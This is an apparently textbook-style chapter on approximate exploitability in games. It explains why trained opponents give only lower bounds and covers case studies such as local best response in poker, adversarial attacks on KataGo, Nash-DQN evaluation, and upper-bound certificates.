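When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers usually estimate the gain from deviating by training an opponent. They freeze the other players' policies, train one player against them by reinforcement learning or search, and report how much higher that player's return is than under its current policy. Researchers often call this difference approximate exploitability.

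### Why the measured gain is only a lower bound

Let $\pi_i'$ be the policy that comes out of the training, the trained response. The deviation gain has two parts:

$$g_i(\pi;\mu)=\underbrace{V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)}_{\text{gain of the trained response}}+\underbrace{V_i^\dagger(\mu)-V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)}_{\text{shortfall}}.$$

A player's gain from deviating is the trained response's improvement over the current policy plus its shortfall from a best response. The shortfall is never negative, because no policy earns more than a best response. The experiment measures only the improvement. A large improvement shows that the player gains by deviating, but a small one may mean either that there is little to gain or that training went badly, so it does not give an upper bound on the gain. If the trained response earns less than the current policy, the experiment shows only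 that the gain is at least zero, which is true of every joint policy.

In the stay-or-go game with $q=0.6$, player 1 can gain 0.4 by deviating from always staying. Suppose training stops early, at a policy that goes with probability 0.1 in each round. This policy is worth 5.21, so its gain is 0.21 and the shortfall is 0.19.

Sampling error is a separate problem. This trained response's return has a standard deviation of 0.63 across runs, so an average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.02. If the average is 5.21, and we know that staying is worth exactly 5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the trained response's gain runs from 0.17 to 0.25. The true deviation gain of 0.4 is well outside this interval, and more runs would only narrow the interval around 0.21.

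Choosing the best of several trained responses by average return can make the estimate too high. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three responses, using two learning algorithms and a one-step greedy rule, and takes the highest average return over 1,000 episodes. The paper correctly describes a learned maximiser as giving a lower bound, but the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the chosen policy's true return. If we picked the best of 100 equally good policies by average return in the stay-or-go example, we would overstate the gain by about 0.05 on average. Running the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes this bias.

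In games with a lot of luck, even a simple average can take an impractical number of runs. The poker program Claudico lost a match to professionals by over 0.09 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), yet after 80,000 hands the result was only marginally statistically significant (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). A technique called AIVAT subtracts an estimate of the luck in each chance event and in each random choice by a player whose policy is known. These corrections average to zero, so they don't bias the result. In a test on a million hands, they cut the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1, so a tenth as many hands are needed.

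### Local best response in poker

Tests of poker programs showed early on how much this method can reveal. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game in which players choose their own bet sizes, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute called local best response, which takes little computation.

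The tester requires no training. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the poker program being tested might hold, and updates these by Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions, using the program's own strategy. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand unless the program folds immediately. This is a legal poker strategy, so on average it can't win more than a best response. When the players alternate seats, the program's strategy breaks even against itself, so the tester's average winnings equal what a player gains by switching from the program's strategy to the tester's.

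The table gives these winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The results for DeepStack, a program that beat professional players, come from Schmid.

| Program | Tester may only fold or call | Tester may also bet the pot or all its chips, late rounds only | Tester has many bet sizes, late rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
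| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Match results between poker programs were a poor guide to how much an opponent could gain against them. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where the matches among the top three were all decided by less than 24 milli-big-blinds per hand. Against this simple tester, both lost more than four times the 750 milli-big-blinds per hand that a player loses by always folding. Act1 lost less to the tester than Slumbot did, even though Slumbot had beaten it in the championship.

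The Full Cards program shows that a tester's failure to find a profitable deviation can be misleading. Full Cards distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only a few bet sizes. When the tester could use only those sizes, it lost 536. An exact best response under the same restriction wins 90, so the tester fell short by 626. With other bet sizes available, the tester won 2,403. Based on the first two tests alone, Full Cards would have seemed about as safe as DeepStack. The tester also failed to beat DeepStack in the third test and in a fourth that allowed many bet sizes in an earlier round. These results are better evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit, but they don't give an upper bound on what an opponent could gain by deviating.

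This tester can win less when it has more options because it is greedy, whereas a true best response never does worse with more options. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, the tester won 5,062 when it used many bet sizes in the last two rounds only, and 619 when it used them from the start. In the second case, it bet too early and made Hyperborean fold before much money was in the pot.

Poker isn't a fully observed stochastic game, because players can't see each other's cards. The lower bound still applies if the tester sees only what a player would see. A tester that could look at the hidden cards might win more than any legal strategy could.

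### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a method that works in many two-player zero-sum games. Their tester learns like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network guides a tree search and trains on the results. The search uses the frozen opponent's policy to predict its moves and, in card games, to work out which cards it is likely to hold.

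They first tried the tester on two small games with hidden information, where they could also compute the exact answer. With a neural network, it found 94 to 97 percent of the players' total deviation gain in Liar's Dice and 86 to 93 percent in Leduc poker. With a table that had a separate entry for each situation, it found 97 percent in Liar's Dice and 99.6 percent in Leduc poker. For Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and training the tester took 150 seconds, so learning makes sense only when the exact calculation is infeasible.

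Different testers find different weaknesses. In a larger poker game with restricted betting, the learned tester found 99 percent of the available gain against an opponent who played at random, while local best response found 65 percent. Against an opponent who always called, local best response found 99 percent because its assumption about future play was exactly right, while the learned tester found only 69 percent. Each result is a lower bound on the available gain, so we can use the larger one.

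Timbers and colleagues then attacked AlphaZero agents they had trained themselves. In Go, the tester learned to beat the agent however much the agent searched, though it learned more slowly when the agent searched more. The attack exploited the scoring rules. Computer Go programs usually count dead stones that human players would remove, and the agent passed in positions it wrongly expected to win under this rule.

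In chess, the tester beat an early version of the agent but failed against every version from 100,000 training steps onwards. A better opponent could certainly have gained, since the final network without search couldn't beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. According to the paper, the tester failed because it never won a game and so had no signal to learn from. The same problem arises whenever a profitable deviation needs a long sequence of correct moves. If a reward comes only after 20 correct choices between two actions, random exploration finds it about once in a million attempts.

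In games like chess and Go, the size of the gain can also be a poor measure of how good a policy is. A strong deterministic program that loses to one clever line of play has the same worst-case result as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training the attack needs. This gives only an upper bound on the training required to beat the policy, because another attack may need less.

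### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Go is fully observed, so it fits the model used here except for the discounting. They trained an adversary on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but had no access to the network's weights.

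The first adversary, trained with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. It won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, and it lost all 1,000 games against a version patched with a rule against premature passing. A second round of training produced a new attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and evaluates it as safe when it is in danger. This adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched program with 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program searches. KataGo is far stronger than any human at that setting, but amateurs can beat the adversary.

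KataGo's developer then added positions from the ring attack to its training. The same adversary won none of its 50 games against a later network. The 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate runs from zero to 7 percent, which is good evidence that this attack no longer worked. After further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching more than a hundred times as much. The earlier interval accounted for sampling error in one adversary's win rate, but not for how much better the best possible opponent could do.

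Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They first attacked KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions for longer. Next they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training each new defender against the latest adversary. New adversaries beat both kinds of defender:

| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
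|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trick involving gifts of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The third defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the original ring attack still works against this defence.

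The nine rounds also include an example of a shortfall. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 looked more robust than the others because they held up fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. But the final adversary beat all of them, even when the defenders searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training.

Beating the final defender at high search settings took more computation than beating the original KataGo, although the separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent of the defender's own training computation. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make an attack take too much computation to find. That would protect against attackers with limited resources, but it would not make the deviation gain small.

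### Comparing trained opponents with exact answers

One way to check a trained opponent is to run it against an exact equilibrium, where even a perfect opponent would gain nothing. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, did this while evaluating Nash-DQN, a neural-network version of the method that solves a matrix game in each state of a two-player zero-sum game. A variant of Nash-DQN adds an exploiter, a second network that learns to respond to the main player during training.

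The test used two randomly generated, fully observed games. The smaller had three states, three actions per player and three rounds, and the larger had six of each. A separate opponent trained for 30,000 episodes against each frozen policy. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it scored as follows:

| Policy under test | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0.224 | 0.620 |
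| Nash-DQN | 0.048 | 0.009 |
| Nash-DQN with exploiter | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Exact equilibrium | −0.014 | −0.041 |

A best response would have scored zero against the exact equilibrium, so the trained opponent fell short by about 0.014 in the smaller game and 0.041 in the larger one. Ding considers this close enough to zero to justify the test. The test can show that self-play did much worse in the larger game. But the two versions of Nash-DQN differ by only 0.027 in that game, which is less than the shortfall, so the test can't reliably show which was closer to equilibrium.

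The same method gave less convincing results on video games. In Boxing, an Atari game, the trained opponent's best average score against Nash-DQN was about −90. The game is symmetric, so an opponent that copied Nash-DQN's policy would average zero, which means the training fell at least 90 points short of a best response. Ding, however, interprets a score of zero or less as a sign that nobody can exploit the policy. In a test on five games with up to five times as much training, the policies remained hard to exploit in all but Double Dunk.

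Other recent papers compute the exact gain wherever they can. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains players inside a learned model of a game but calculates their Nash gap in the real one, so errors in the model can't create or hide a profitable deviation. It does this for games with hidden information, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses exact best responses, because matches against fixed opponents can reward programs that exploit those opponents' quirks but can be exploited by others.

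The largest exact calculations here are in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026). To compare ways of estimating advantages during training, Fan and Farina computed the exact gains from deviating in three games with hidden information, each with between 23 and 52 million situations that the players can tell apart. The standard estimator adds up prediction errors along a sampled run of play, including those caused by the players' own random choices later on. Equilibrium policies in these games often have to be random, so this noise remains even when the estimated values are perfect. Averaging over the possible later actions removes it.

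The new estimator lowered exact exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with every baseline. A learned tester might well have missed this improvement, since the one used in Leduc poker found between 86 and 99.6 percent of the available gain. Fan and Farina report the average gain over players, so in a two-player game the Nash gap could be up to twice their figure.

For larger games, they had to rely on matches against other programs. Their program beat the previous best at Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game. In poker, it beat Slumbot by an average of 0.033 big blinds per hand over a million hands, with a margin of error of 0.019. We can't infer from these results how much an opponent trained specifically to exploit the program would win.

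Trained opponents remain common in large games. *NashPG* (2025) computes the exact gain from deviating in two small poker games and, in large ones, trains a new opponent for 10,000 updates at each checkpoint. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains opponents against Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and finds that the opponents' average reward drops to about 0.25 units per round against more advanced versions of Solly. This drop could mean that Solly became harder to exploit or that its weaknesses became harder for small neural networks to learn.

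### When we can bound the shortfall

A trained response becomes much more informative if we also have an upper bound on the best-response value. Let $W$ be the trained response's value from state $s$, and let $U$ be a function that satisfies the certificate conditions from the previous section. Then

$$W-V_i^\pi(s)\;\le\; g_i(\pi;s)\;\le\; U(s)-V_i^\pi(s),$$

and the shortfall is at most $U(s)-W$.

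In the stay-or-go game with $q=0.6$, a slightly loose certificate for player 1 is $U(s_0)=5.6$ and $U(s_1)=6.2$. It passes all the checks, since staying gives 5.54, going gives 5.58, and being in $s_1$ gives 6.18. Staying is worth 5, so player 1 can gain at most 0.6. The trained response that goes with probability 0.1 gained at least 0.17, according to its confidence interval. The most player 1 can gain is therefore between 0.17 and 0.6, with the same confidence.

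We can narrow this interval from either side. If we train the response until it always goes at once, the lower end rises to 0.4, apart from sampling error. The tighter certificate from the previous section lowers the upper end to 0.4. When the two ends meet, we know the gain exactly, even if neither the training method nor the search for $U$ came with a guarantee.

Sometimes the range of payoffs provides a good enough upper bound. If a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, KataGo scores 0.5 against itself, so no opponent can gain more than 0.5 by deviating. With 95 percent confidence, the adversary that won 1,007 of 1,052 games has a win rate between 94.3 and 96.9 percent, so the deviation gain is between 0.443 and 0.5. If the adversary had never won, the gain could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

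In small games, the exact best-response value can serve as $U$. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses it in two simplified forms of poker to grade programs that learn to exploit weak opponents, reporting the fraction of the possible winnings that each program obtains. A high fraction in a small game suggests that the training method works, but doesn't bound how far the method falls short in a larger one.

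### Training against the tester

A learner can also use the tester during training and try to make the measured gain small. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, do this for games with continuous actions, such as choosing how to divide a budget. In the notation used here, they look for a joint policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\pi'}\;\sum_i\Big[V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)\Big].$$

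The method trains the players' policies and the candidate deviations $\pi'$ at the same time. Since best responses can jump, as player 1's does at $q=5/9$, a single candidate has to keep relearning, and training may cycle. One version of the method therefore trains a neural network that takes the whole joint policy as input and outputs a response for each player. Another keeps several candidate responses per player and uses the best one at each step. The other candidates keep learning at a slower rate, because otherwise the same one could be chosen every time and the rest would never improve. Both versions did better than earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

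This training minimises the measured gain, which is the true gain minus the shortfall, so it can succeed by increasing the shortfall. In one variant of the stay-or-go game, player 1 controls both states, currently always stays, and plans to share with probability $y$ in $s_1$. The best response is to go and always share, which gains 4 whatever $y$ is. Suppose the tester starts from the current policy, begins play in $s_0$ and follows the gradient. If $y$ is above 5/9, the gradient favours going, so the tester learns to go and then to share, and eventually measures a gain of 4. If $y$ is below 5/9, it never leaves $s_0$ and measures zero. A learner could therefore reduce the measured gain from 4 to 0 by lowering $y$ below 5/9, without changing the true gain.

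Similarly, after nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on, but 81 percent against a separately trained adversary. That adversary had no access to the earlier defenders and started from a version of the original attack that had not yet learned the ring trick. Testing the defender only against the attacks used to train it would have missed this weakness.

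A fair test therefore needs new opponents, trained and tuned against the final policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 configurations of one attack method, which gives an idea of how many opponents to try. In its tests, the settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. These attackers tampered with what an agent observed instead of playing against it, but a trained opponent also has settings to tune, and poor settings increase its shortfall.
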